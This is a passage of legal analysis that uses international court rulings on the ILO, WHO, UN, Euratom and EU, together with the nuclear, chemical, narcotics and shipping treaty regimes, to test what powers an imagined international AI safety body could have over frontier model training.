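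Opinion No. 13 gave the ILO's conference considerable discretion to decide whether a convention needed supporting provisions, and how many. If someone argued that a rule on employers was primary rather than supporting, the proper authorities would have to judge the circumstances, and a dispute could go to the Court. The judges refused to define the limits of this discretion in advance.

There were other protections against overreach. Any government could object to an agenda item, which then needed a two-thirds vote to stay, and the ILO had "no legislative power". The judges described its competence as exceedingly broad for studying and proposing, and almost wholly confined to those activities. Later courts applied similar reasoning about necessary means to bodies with stronger powers, but the ruling on bakers covers only what an organisation may put in a draft.

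### Hazardous methods and dangerous products

Suppose a treaty creates a body to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier AI and says little else. The body wants to prohibit developers from letting half-trained models run their own code on machines connected to the internet. This would closely resemble a ban on white lead, because the body would examine a method of production only where the danger lies in the method. A developer could still train the same model on isolated machines, perhaps more slowly and at greater expense, and the extra cost would be an incidental effect of the ban.

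The ruling on bakers would help the body with cases at the edge of its mandate. If the treaty covered only commercial developers, a university laboratory might use the same dangerous method in the same data centre. The rule for companies might then not work unless it also applied to the university, whose position would be much like the master baker's.

The 1926 ruling gives less support to the ban on algorithm research in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Supporters of the ban could argue, as the ILO's supporters did, that the main rule fails without it. But the 1926 ruling concerned the same work done by a different person, whereas a mathematician may study algorithms without taking part in a large training run.

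A cap on the scale of training is harder to fit into the analogy. The nearest equivalent for the ILO would be a limit on how many metres of cloth a mill could weave. The ILO could reduce a mill's output by limiting working hours, but the harm there was exhaustion, which came from the work rather than the cloth. A frontier model may be dangerous because of the abilities that customers pay for. For instance, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software is useful to criminals as well as to the engineers who repair them. No change in how such a model is made will remove the danger without also changing the product.

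The ban on phosphorus matches is a partial answer, since it removed a whole product from sale. But matchmakers could use other chemicals, and people could go on buying matches. A developer that may not train above a certain size has no such substitute if the model's value comes from its size. Calling the effect on production incidental seems strained when the whole point of the rule is to limit the product.

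The cap may still fall within the body's competence. The ILO could not deal with the output of cloth because nothing in its purposes concerned cloth. If states give a body the task of preventing dangerously capable models, limiting those models is its main task, and it need not argue that the limit is incidental to something else. The Court said that the ILO could not be excluded from matters the treaty had specifically given it just because they involved methods of production. On this reading, which seems the better one, the body's competence depends on which danger the treaty describes. A mandate to prevent accidents during training would support a rule on isolated machines but would not easily support a cap on what a finished model can do.

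Even the wider mandate would determine only which subjects an AI body could address. The ILO was competent to deal with white phosphorus but could not ban it in any factory, and the AI body would likewise need a separate power to impose a cap.

The Court's line on economic questions is more useful for deciding who gets an exemption from a cap. The technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be doing safety work if it exempted a medical model because tests and safeguards showed that the model was safe. But if it decided that medicine deserves more computing power than advertising, it would be organising production, which is close to what the judges said the ILO could not do. It could still consider the economic effects of its own rules, just as the ILO could take account of a fall in production before adopting a measure. For example, it could ask how many drug projects a cap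 would delay, without acquiring a mandate to develop drugs.

These rulings don't limit what states may agree to in future. The Court was interpreting an existing treaty, and its answer on production depended entirely on that text. States could explicitly give a new body the power to cap training, or authority over the whole AI industry. The Court's reasoning matters when a treaty is vague or silent. In 1926 the Court interpreted silence in the ILO's favour, reasoning that if states had wanted to prevent it from using measures essential to protecting workers, they would have said so in the treaty. A government that wants to keep a safety body away from algorithm research would therefore be unwise to rely on a court to infer that limit.

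## How far can powers be implied from a safety purpose?

If a treaty states a safety purpose but lists few powers, many of the international body's powers have to be implied. The two leading opinions of the International Court of Justice on implied powers applied the same test but reached different results. In 1949 the Court read a substantial unwritten power into the UN Charter. In 1996 it refused to read one into the constitution of the World Health Organization, although the subject was nuclear war and the WHO exists to protect the health of all peoples.

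### A claim for injured staff

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. After this and other tragedies among people working for the UN, the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could bring an international claim against a state responsible for such an injury. It asked separately about damage to the UN and damage to the victim or the victim's family. Traditionally, the victim's own state claimed for the victim's loss, and the Charter did not mention the UN doing so.

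*Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (International Court of Justice, 1949) derived the UN's rights from its purposes and functions, stated or implied. Governments had given the UN its own organs and tasks and had promised to assist it. It could not carry out those tasks effectively if fifty-eight or more foreign ministries had to act together to bring a claim. The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, which might include the cost of replacing someone on a distant mission.

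The claim for the victim's loss was harder to decide, and the Court set out its test in addressing it. An organisation has an unwritten power if its treaty confers that power "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". The Court took this principle from the 1926 ruling on bakers, which concerned only what the ILO could put in a draft convention.

The court applied the test by reasoning that the UN had to send people on dangerous missions, and that they needed protection to do the work properly. An agent's own government might have no legal ground for a claim, or no wish to make one. An agent who relied on that government for protection might also lose the independence from it that the Charter required, and a stateless agent had no government to rely on. Eleven of the fifteen judges therefore concluded that the UN itself had to be able to seek compensation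 for the victim.

Judge Hackworth, an American, was one of the four who dissented. He argued that an organisation has only the implied powers it needs to exercise those its treaty expressly grants. He saw no such need here, since the victim's own state could usually bring a claim. The majority evidently thought a power could be "essential" even if the organisation could have functioned, though poorly, without it.

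A lawyer for the imagined AI safety body could make a similar argument that its one-sentence mandate to prevent disasters implies a power to halt training, because a dangerous run might finish in weeks and 193 governments would take longer than that to agree on a response. The argument is respectable, but it overlooks a condition in the 1949 opinion. By ten votes to five, the judges held that the UN could claim for a victim's loss only where a state had broken an obligation it already owed to the UN. The implied power enforced an existing duty, whereas a stop order would impose a new one on a government that had never agreed to halt training. The opinion would better support a claim against a government whose police had beaten one of the body's inspectors.

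### The WHO and nuclear weapons

In May 1993 the WHO's assembly asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution, given the effects on health and the environment. The assembly reasoned that health services could do little for the victims of even one nuclear weapon, so the only remedy was to prevent its use. In its view, prevention required clarity about whether such use was lawful, which governments disputed.

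*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* recounts the advice that the WHO's own legal counsel gave the assembly before it voted. The counsel said that the effects of nuclear weapons on health fell squarely within the WHO's mandate, and that the assembly could also consider whether using them would violate the WHO's constitution, but that their lawfulness in general was normally outside its competence. Britain, France, Russia and the United States objected to the request, but the assembly approved it in a secret ballot by 73 votes to 40.

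A UN agency may ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion only on legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court decided by eleven votes to three that the World Health Organization's question about whether such use would be lawful fell outside that scope. The Court accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take preventive measures to protect people in case someone used them. But those effects are the same whether or not the use is lawful. None of the WHO's twenty-two listed functions depended on the legality of what had made people ill, so the question lacked a "sufficient connection" with them.

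The judges answered the argument about prevention by saying that the WHO could take only those preventive actions that fell within its listed functions. They noted that a 1987 WHO report had itself called preventing nuclear war the only approach to treating the effects of such a war, but had declined to outline the political steps for doing so. The same reasoning could apply to an AI safety body. Even if stopping a training run were the only sure way to prevent a disaster, a body whose functions were to study and advise would be limited to those means.

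The Court then turned to the principle of speciality. It quoted the 1949 test but did not think that the WHO's purposes necessarily implied a power to address the legality of weapons. It also quoted a 1927 opinion on the European Commission of the Danube, which supervised shipping on the river. The Commission had only the functions its statute gave it, but could exercise them "to their full extent" unless the statute restricted them. Speciality therefore limits the functions a body has but does not require it to use them cautiously.

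The judges also relied on the division of labour within the UN. The Charter gives the UN general powers and links it to specialised agencies, each with powers in one sector. The use of force, the regulation of armaments and disarmament belong to the UN, and the judges held that the WHO's responsibilities for health could not encroach on them. They found it difficult to see what "specialised agency" would mean if an agency could take up the legality of a weapon merely because the weapon might affect its objectives. On the same day, the judges answered a separate question about nuclear weapons from the General Assembly, whose competence is much wider.

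Under this reasoning, an AI safety body set up as a UN specialised agency would struggle to claim an implied power over a model that an army was training as a weapon, however dangerous the model, because the regulation of armaments belongs to the UN itself. The agency could more easily claim an implied power over civilian training, since no other UN agency has the power to regulate it. If states created the body outside the UN system, the argument from the Charter would largely no longer apply, though the principle of speciality still would.

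### The dissenting judges

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (1996) presents medical evidence that about 80% of doctors, nurses and other health workers would be among the dead and injured after a nuclear attack, so planning to treat the victims afterwards would do little good. The WHO works mainly in preventive medicine, and Koroma thought that putting such matters outside its competence "borders on the unreal and smacks of cynicism".

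In his dissent (International Court of Justice, 1996), Weeramantry attacked the Court's use of speciality by giving examples of subjects that concern two agencies at once. Ventilation in aircraft could concern both the WHO and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and unhealthy conditions in paint factories could concern both the WHO and the ILO. He argued that the agencies were never a "fretwork pattern" of parts that fit together without overlapping. He also noted that in 1969 the WHO had referred to the need for a rapid agreement to prohibit chemical and biological weapons. If the legal status of those weapons was the WHO's business, he argued, so was that of nuclear weapons. The majority thought that isolated passages in a few resolutions did not amount to a practice of addressing legality.

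Dapo Akande, an international lawyer, argued in the *European Journal of International Law* in 1998 that the Court had read the WHO's competence too narrowly, and that two UN organisations may deal with the same matter, each for its own purposes.

The best reply is that agencies can share a subject without sharing powers over it. The WHO can study how cabin air affects passengers and recommend better ventilation, but that does not give it the power to declare an aircraft fit to fly. The majority accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, and denied only its power to ask a legal question whose answer would not have changed its work. On that narrow ground the opinion is defensible. Its remark about encroachment is too sweeping, because it suggests that once a subject belongs to one organisation, the others may not deal with it, and Weeramantry's examples make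 that hard to believe.

Koroma's argument is harder to answer. If treatment is hopeless, a health organisation that may deal only with effects can do very little. A defender of the majority can reply that a legal opinion alone would not have prevented a war, and that the WHO could still publish evidence and propose conventions on health matters. But the Court's remarks about disarmament suggest that it would not have counted a convention against nuclear weapons as a health matter.

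*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) argues that the majority misread the WHO's request. On Shahabuddeen's reading, the WHO was asking whether a member that used nuclear weapons would break its obligations to the WHO. An organisation has a practical reason to ask this, since it may be able to act against a member whose breach obstructs its work. The majority found that the WHO had no competence in the matter. This implied that members owed it no such obligation, which answered the question the majority claimed to be unable to answer. The majority responded that the WHO could not seek an interpretation of its constitution on matters outside its functions, but this rather assumes the point in dispute. An AI safety body would benefit from an express right to ask whether a member has broken the treaty.

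### Reactors

The 1996 opinion separates the effects of a hazard from its legality, not from its causes. Two rulings by what is now the Court of Justice of the European Union deal more directly with causes. They bind the EU's institutions and members under the EU's own treaties, but judges interpreting another organisation's treaty need not follow them. They are still worth citing because the EU makes binding law under limited powers, and its judges have had to explain in detail where those powers stop. A government outside Europe could fairly object that EU members have accepted more integration than it ever would.

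The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, is a separate organisation that shares the EU's institutions. In 1998 it was preparing to join the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers installations such as power stations. An organisation that joins must declare how much of the convention's subject matter lies within its competence. The Council, where the member governments sit, listed only radiation protection and public information about emergencies. The European Commission sued because it thought Euratom's competence also covered licensing systems, safety assessments, siting, design and operation.

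The wording of the Euratom Treaty seemed to favour the Council, since the treaty has no section on nuclear power stations. Its chapter on health lets Euratom set "basic standards", defined as maximum doses, maximum levels of exposure and contamination, and principles for monitoring workers' health. Even the Commission conceded that Euratom could not regulate the opening and operation of installations, but maintained that the resulting risk was within Euratom's competence.

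In *Commission v Council* (2002), the Court of Justice of the European Communities mostly agreed with the Commission. It read the health chapter broadly, in light of the treaty's aim of eliminating hazards to life and health. It refused to draw an "artificial distinction" between public health and the safety of radiation sources, because nobody could protect the public from radiation without controlling its sources.

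Euratom's powers over a radiation source varied widely. It could not authorise anyone to build or run a power station, but it could pass a law requiring member states to operate an authorisation system to protect health. It could also require them to draw up emergency plans. For design, construction and operation, the judges relied only on the Commission's power to make recommendations. Euratom's competence over siting came from a provision on plans for disposing of radioactive waste. The ruling therefore supports the claim that Euratom had "competence" over reactor design only in the sense that it could give advice.

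This ruling is compatible with the 1996 opinion, even though the two reached different results on a health mandate and nuclear danger. A reactor's safety affects how much radiation reaches the people nearby, but a bomb burns people just as badly whether or not it is legal.

The Euratom ruling is more encouraging for an AI safety body than any decision of the International Court. Training gives a model its dangerous abilities, much as a reactor produces radiation, so a body charged with protecting the public from those abilities could argue that it must control their source. If its treaty let it set binding safety standards, the body might also have an implied power to require states to license large training runs, though national regulators would still grant or refuse each licence. The ruling does not support a power to give orders to a particular developer, because Euratom had no such power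 over a particular reactor.

The analogy has two weaknesses. First, Euratom already had an express power to make binding standards, and the judges treated an authorisation system as a supplement to them. A body with power only to study AI would have no such standards to supplement. Second, Euratom is also supposed to help nuclear industries grow, and its health chapter is in the part of the treaty on encouraging progress in nuclear energy. Its members had therefore agreed to some common action on production, which governments founding a narrow safety body would have refused.

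### Ashtrays

The same court, the Court of Justice of the European Communities, was much stricter in *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), where it annulled a directive banning nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The directive was a single-market measure, and the treaty excluded any harmonisation of national laws to protect health. The court held that lawmakers could not get round this exclusion by using a different article of the treaty. It added that health could be a decisive factor in a market measure, provided that the measure really did improve the market.

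The judges considered whether the ban removed obstacles to trade or distortions of competition for each kind of advertising. Newspapers cross borders, and national restrictions on tobacco advertisements were tightening, so a common ban in the press could have prevented likely obstacles to trade. Some sports events moved from one country to another because of different rules on sponsorship, which could have justified a ban on certain kinds of sponsorship. Neither argument justified a ban on advertising on posters and ashtrays. Advertising agencies in permissive countries had an advantage over their competitors elsewhere, but the judges called the effects on competition "remote and indirect". They required an appreciable distortion, because national laws often differ and a power to remove the smallest distortion would have been practically unlimited.

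The judges could not rewrite the directive to keep the parts that might have been valid, so they annulled all of it. Lawmakers then adopted a narrower ban in 2003, which the court upheld in 2006 after another German challenge.

An AI safety body could easily make the ashtray mistake, since almost every decision about AI has some conceivable connection with safety. Cheap electricity lowers the cost of training, and universities produce engineers who may one day build a dangerous model. If such connections were enough, a mandate to prevent disasters would cover energy policy and university admissions. The tobacco ruling supports requiring the body to show how a particular rule would reduce a particular danger by more than a trivial amount.

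The ruling also allows a valid prohibition to include provisions that do not directly serve its main purpose, if they are necessary to stop people from circumventing it. This supports the ban on algorithm research in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues better than the 1926 ruling on bakers does, since better algorithms could let developers get around the limit on compute. Supporters would still have to show why each kind of research had to be in the ban. A restriction on research that had little effect on the compute needed for dangerous models would fail, as the ban on advertising on ashtrays did.

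### Four questions to ask about a rule

No court has combined these cases into a single test, but together they suggest four questions that a government or a judge could ask about a rule on AI training:

1. Is the rule's purpose within the body's mandate?
2. Does the treaty grant the power to make the rule, or does the body need that power to carry out a function that the treaty grants?
3. Is there a real link between the rule and the hazard?
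4. Does the rule leave the organisation of production to others?

The question about purpose comes from the 1922 opinion on farming methods and the tobacco ruling, in which judges asked what a measure was really for and compared the answer with the treaty. Courts differ on how generously to read a mandate. The European judges read Euratom's health chapter broadly so that it would work in practice, while the International Court went through the WHO's functions and found none that fitted. They may have differed partly because a broad reading would have taken the WHO into disarmament, which was already the UN's responsibility.

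The 1949 and 1996 opinions are the main authorities on whether a body has an unwritten power, and they are hard to reconcile on what counts as necessary. The inconvenience of assembling fifty-eight foreign ministries helped to establish a power in 1949, but the hopelessness of treating the victims of a nuclear war did not do so in 1996. A cautious lawyer would look for a function listed in the treaty and ask whether the body could perform it effectively without the extra power, which is close to what Hackworth wanted. The lawyer would also assume that judges will demand more proof of necessity when a power imposes new duties on states. Judges have not stated this as a rule, but the powers they implied in 1926 and 1949 imposed no such duties.

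The courts found a real link between reactor safety and public health, but not between the legality of using nuclear weapons and the treatment of their victims, or between tobacco advertising on ashtrays and trade. There was little doubt about the hazard in any of these cases, because judges knew that radiation and tobacco were dangerous, whereas experts disagree about which AI training runs are. The tobacco ruling still gives some guidance. It would have let lawmakers act against obstacles to trade that were likely but had not yet appeared, though not against an abstract risk of them. By analogy, an AI safety body would not have to wait for a disaster, but it would need evidence that one was a realistic prospect.

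The question about production has the weakest legal basis. It comes from the 1922 opinion and Euratom's lack of power to authorise reactors, each of which depended on a particular treaty. The limits also differed, because Euratom could make states run a licensing system for an industry, which is well beyond anything the ILO could do to farms. The question is still useful when a treaty does not specify whether a body has a power. A body that sets safety conditions for training, and leaves developers to decide what to build within them, is much less likely to need a power its members never gave it.

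The imagined body's stop order would do well on three of the questions, because its purpose is to prevent a disaster, it responds to something monitors found in a particular model, and it leaves the rest of the industry alone. It fails on power, because a one-sentence mandate states a purpose but grants no function for which the order could be necessary. If the treaty also required the body to inspect training runs, and required states to keep a run from continuing until the inspection was complete, an implied power to order a short pause would be much easier to defend, though an indefinite halt would still need its own article.

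## How do existing safety treaties control production without running the industry?

Most existing safety treaties control an industry by having officials count a dangerous material, inspect plants or set standards, and they leave governments and companies to decide what to make. The treaties on nuclear material, chemical weapons and ships work this way. The narcotics treaty goes further and limits how much of each drug a country may manufacture. The negotiators of these four regimes knew they were regulating producers and wrote down many of the limits on the regulators' powers, whereas in 1922 the judges had to work out the ILO's limits from a treaty about labour.

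### Counting nuclear material

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning accounting checks and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state signs its own agreement with the IAEA. The model for these agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, limits safeguards to "the exclusive purpose of verifying" that nuclear material is not used in nuclear explosives.

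IAEA inspections resemble a bank audit. The state keeps accounts of its uranium, plutonium and thorium, and inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements. The IAEA then reports how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is.

The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures do not cap production. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium, or over 5,000 significant quantities, and may keep it as long as the IAEA can account for it.

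IAEA inspectors have to visit often enough that nobody could divert a "significant quantity" of nuclear material between visits, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Because the agency is short of money, any change to its figures becomes a political argument among its members.

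Several clauses in the IAEA's model agreement protect the industry. Inspectors must avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development or interfering unduly in the operation of its plants. They may ask only for the minimum information they need, must protect trade secrets, and can read sensitive designs on the state's premises instead of taking copies. Mining and ore processing are exempt. A state may also withdraw material for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine reactor, without giving the IAEA classified information about that use.

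None of this lets the IAEA close a reactor. Its Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states, can report a state to the UN Security Council if the Board finds that inspectors cannot rule out diversion. The Board can also call on a state to act without delay if it decides that an action is essential and urgent for verification, even if the state has started a formal dispute. A similar clause would suit an AI treaty because it would let an AI body demand access to a training run before a dispute over that access was settled.

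### Weapons research without nuclear material

In 1991 inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which the IAEA had been inspecting for years. Many governments had assumed that the IAEA could check only the material a state declared. *IAEA Safeguards Staying Ahead of the Game* (2019), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, says the IAEA's Board then confirmed that inspectors must also look for undeclared material. Some governments still dispute this, although the negotiators of the model agreement had rejected a South African proposal to limit inspections to reported material.

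In *IAEA Legal Standards*, two American lawyers, Joyner and Ford, disagreed about the wording of safeguards agreements, which cover "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities. Ford argued that this includes material a state has hidden, while Joyner thought it was enough that no declared material had been diverted. Ford's reading is stronger, because under Joyner's a state could escape inspection by leaving material off its list.

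Warhead research that uses no nuclear material is a harder case. An engineer can test the conventional explosives for a bomb, or simulate the explosion on a computer, without any uranium. In November 2011 the IAEA reported that Iran appeared to have done both, which Iran denied.

Joyner argued in Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013) that the IAEA had no mandate to investigate such research, because safeguards exist to verify that nuclear material is not diverted, and a simulation is not material. He also denied that the Board could settle the matter by interpretation, because it included only 35 of the IAEA's 162 members at the time, and because each safeguards agreement is a treaty between two parties, so one party cannot change its meaning alone.

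In 1995, the Board accepted a statement calling for a system that could verify whether declarations were complete. Joyner also read this statement as referring to a future agreement, the Additional Protocol, which states could choose to sign and which Iran has not brought into force. This reading is too narrow, because according to the same statement, some of the stronger measures were expected to rest on existing agreements.

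The IAEA can treat warhead research as evidence without having a mandate over it. A government that is designing a warhead may well have hidden material, and inspectors may learn from its laboratories where to look. Under the model agreement, the IAEA can carry out a special inspection, with access to additional information and places, if it cannot otherwise do its job. VCDNP notes that the Board reaffirmed this right in 1992.

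Joyner's argument is much stronger against treating the research itself as a breach of the safeguards agreement. If inspectors found a warhead simulation but no sign of missing or hidden nuclear material, Iran might have broken its NPT promise not to make nuclear weapons, but it would be hard to show that Iran had diverted any material. Even the Additional Protocol requires states to declare research that uses no nuclear material only when it concerns the fuel cycle, such as work on enrichment.

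The Security Council offered a way around the problem in 2010, when it ordered Iran to cooperate with the IAEA on the suspected military work. Joyner objected that one international organisation cannot enlarge another's authority "by fiat". That may be true of the safeguards agreement, but the Council can impose a separate duty on Iran, and the IAEA has agreed to assist the Council on request. The Board has drawn on both sources of authority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, in November 2025 it asked for quarterly reports on Iran's safeguards agreement and on the relevant Council resolutions.

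The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive until 2003. The agency's Board closed the inquiry without resolving the legal dispute. An AI treaty that required inspectors only to account for chips could lead to a similar dispute if they found plans for a much more efficient training algorithm. Inspectors could reasonably treat the plans as a clue to a hidden training run, but the treaty would need another clause to make the algorithm itself a violation.

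### Chemicals and their purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 could not ban all poisons, because industry needs many of them. Chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in 1915, also disinfects drinking water. The convention therefore treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as farming or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A company with hundreds of tonnes of a nerve gas ingredient and no customers would struggle to show that its stock met this test.

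The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals of greatest concern and applies stricter rules to them. Schedule 1, the first list, covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. The convention also covers thousands of plants that handle nothing on the lists, because a plant that makes ordinary products might also be able to make weapons.

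The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a government to declare any site that made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a plant making a single such chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in several nerve and blister agents. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

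These thresholds bring a plant to inspectors' attention without limiting its output. A site that grows from 500 tonnes a year to 5,000 moves into a different reporting range but needs no international permission. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) chooses sites partly at random and sends inspectors to look mainly for Schedule 1 chemicals. They have no reason to judge how much paint or other ordinary product the plant makes.

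The annex also limits the burden of inspections. Inspectors must give 120 hours' notice, may stay no longer than 24 hours unless the state agrees to more, and may visit a site under these rules at most twice a year. A country with 100 declared sites of the relevant kinds can receive no more than eight of these inspections a year, and no country can receive more than 20. The inspected state may manage inspectors' access to protect its secrets.

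Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to implement the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article XI Economic and Technological Development*). Governments keep the right to research, produce and trade chemicals for permitted purposes, and they may not use the convention to justify measures it does not provide for or permit. Zanders describes the article as an incentive for states that had never possessed or faced chemical weapons to join and open their factories to inspection.

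The purpose-based definition was difficult to apply to tear gas and similar chemicals. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that these are toxic chemicals, and so count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose. The convention permits law enforcement, including domestic riot control, but forbids the use of riot control agents as a method of warfare, so whether a canister of tear gas is legal depends on its intended use.

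In 2002 Russian forces pumped a powerful sedative into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, killing more than 120 of the hostages. Governments disagreed for years about whether this counted as law enforcement, a purpose for which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the use of toxic chemicals. In 2021 the convention's members decided, over Russia's opposition, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system was inconsistent with law enforcement. A rule based on purposes therefore needs someone with the authority to decide what each purpose covers, and reaching a decision may take two decades.

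### Quotas for drugs

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, amended in 1972, comes closest to setting production quotas. It requires governments to limit the manufacture, trade and use of listed drugs to medical and scientific purposes. Each year, every government sends the International Narcotics Control Board, a body of 13 independent experts, an estimate of how much of each drug its country will need.

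The Board examines each government's estimates and may ask for explanations. It can amend a figure only with the government's consent, but if the two disagree, it can publish its own figure. If a government sends no estimates, the Board makes them itself.

A country's limit for manufacture and imports follows from these figures. Suppose a country expects to use 100 kg of morphine in medicine, exports 40 kg and adds 10 kg to its stocks. It may make and import 150 kg in total. If it makes and imports 165 kg and still has the extra 15 kg at the end of the year, the Board deducts that amount from the next year's limit. A government can submit a higher estimate during the year, for example after an earthquake.

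The convention controls opium even more closely. A country that grows poppies for opium must have a national agency that chooses the plots, licenses the farmers and buys the whole crop within four months of the harvest. The national government, rather than the Board, therefore runs the industry. Governments also license drug manufacturers, except for state enterprises, as *Manufacture and Importation of Drugs* explains. The Board has no inspectors who can enter a factory uninvited. If a country seriously endangers the convention's aims, the Board's strongest response is to recommend that other countries stop trading drugs with it.

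The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, a history in the UN's legal library, traces this arrangement to the League of Nations' drug treaties, which relied on "indirect control", meaning that international bodies supervised governments and governments dealt with the producers. A cap on training could work the same way. The 1961 convention is good evidence that states will accept an international limit on output if they administer it themselves.

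The industry is protected mainly because the limit starts from medical need. The Board must try both to keep drugs available for medicine and to prevent their abuse. It also may not question a government's statistics on drugs held for "special purposes", which include military use.

Even so, limits on quantity can lead to decisions about who gets to produce. By the late 1970s the world was growing more opium poppies than medicine required, and the UN's Economic and Social Council asked importing countries to support the traditional suppliers. In 1981 the United States required its drug companies to buy at least 80% of their imported narcotic raw material from India and Turkey. A few other countries, including Australia and France, shared the rest. The convention did not impose this division, but once production had to match a fixed need, somebody had to decide whose farmers would meet it.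 If states capped the world's total training compute, somebody would likewise have to decide who could use it.

The convention has been much easier to update than the nuclear rules. When the WHO finds that a new substance is liable to abuse and harm similar to those of drugs already listed, a UN commission can add it to the lists, and the decision binds each party as soon as that party is notified. A party can ask for a review but must comply in the meantime. The Additional Protocol also has a simplified way to update its lists of nuclear activities and equipment, but it requires a working group, and VCDNP found in 2019 that the Board had never convened one in more than twenty years. By then, a group of nuclear exporters had reached the thirteenth version of its own list.

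### How ships are built

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, regulates shipbuilding by setting goals for the finished ship. In 2010 it adopted construction standards for new oil tankers and bulk carriers at least 150 metres long. These ships must be designed for a working life of 25 years in North Atlantic conditions, with hulls strong enough to withstand them.

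The IMO leaves detailed rules, such as how thick the steel must be, to classification societies. These are mostly private organisations that write technical rules and survey ships, often on behalf of the state where a ship is registered. IMO auditors check whether a society's rules would achieve the goals the IMO has set. Twelve societies passed the first of these audits in 2016. The surveyors who inspect the ships work for the societies or for national authorities.

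These standards affect a shipyard's designs, materials and costs, but they do not determine how many tankers it builds or which yard wins a contract. They resemble the ILO's rule on white lead in this respect.

Shipping countries had worried from the start that the organisation would go further. Its founding treaty, signed in 1948, included work on discriminatory and unfair commercial practices, but required the organisation to leave matters to "the normal processes of international shipping business" where these could settle them. Some countries were still worried, and the treaty took ten years to enter into force. Denmark, Norway and Sweden declared that they might withdraw if the organisation extended its activities to purely commercial or economic matters. For years afterwards, the organisation kept mainly to technical work. The threat to leave probably restrained it more than the treaty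 did, since the treaty gave it some commercial functions.

### Promoting and policing

Besides carrying out inspections, the IAEA has a statutory duty to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. For example, it helps countries use radiation to treat cancer and advises those that want to build reactors. This help was part of the bargain under which states without nuclear weapons accepted inspectors.

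Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes copying this double mandate. His International AI Agency would develop safety standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance with them, and promote research and access to the technology. It would start with cooperation between national AI safety institutes and might eventually send auditors into data centres. Belfield says the agency would promote frontier development and make sure it was safe, rather than try to prevent it.

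The promotional half would probably attract members. A country with no frontier developers has little to gain from inspections of other countries' data centres, but it might join for training, computing power and a say in joint projects. Belfield notes that more than 90% of UN members belong to the IAEA.

But a body told to promote AI has a development mandate. Belfield's agency would help countries build skills and computing infrastructure and would set joint priorities for projects that use AI for the public good, so it would decide, in part, how AI develops. This mandate would not automatically give the agency power to issue orders, just as the IAEA cannot order a country to build or close a reactor. But it would change how lawyers interpret gaps in the treaty. An agency charged with increasing AI's contribution to health could plausibly defend exempting medical models from a cap as part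 of its job, whereas a pure safety body could not exempt them merely because medicine seemed a worthy use of computing power.

Promoting an industry can also conflict with regulating it. The United States once gave both tasks to its Atomic Energy Commission, but Congress split the commission up in 1974, largely because critics thought it could not regulate an industry it was promoting. An AI agency that had helped finance a model might likewise be slow to find it dangerous.

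The Chemical Weapons Convention is a narrower alternative, because Article XI mainly requires governments not to hamper chemistry and to facilitate exchange. It does not give the OPCW a general task of expanding chemical production. The OPCW does not fully separate enforcement from promotion, since it also supports capacity-building and describes enforcing the ban while promoting peaceful exchange as "a very delicate balancing-act". Still, an AI safety body could accept a duty not to hamper development and leave promotion to another organisation, such as WAICO.

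The agency would then need another way to attract members. Belfield suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This would be a powerful incentive, but a country that lost access to the chips would find it harder to use AI as well as to train it. A government could reasonably call that a restraint on its AI development generally.

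### From substances to computation

| Regime | What it controls | Trigger | Who inspects | Protection for industry | Test of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Nuclear material in peaceful use | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which guide inspections | IAEA | Exclusive purpose; duty not to hamper development | Iran's suspected warhead research |
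| Chemical | Toxic chemicals, according to purpose | Declaration above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some chemicals | OPCW | Article XI; limits on visits | Riot control agents and the Moscow theatre |
| Narcotics | Quantity and use of listed drugs | Each country's yearly estimate of need | National authorities; the Board checks their figures | Limits start from medical need | US preference for Indian and Turkish suppliers |
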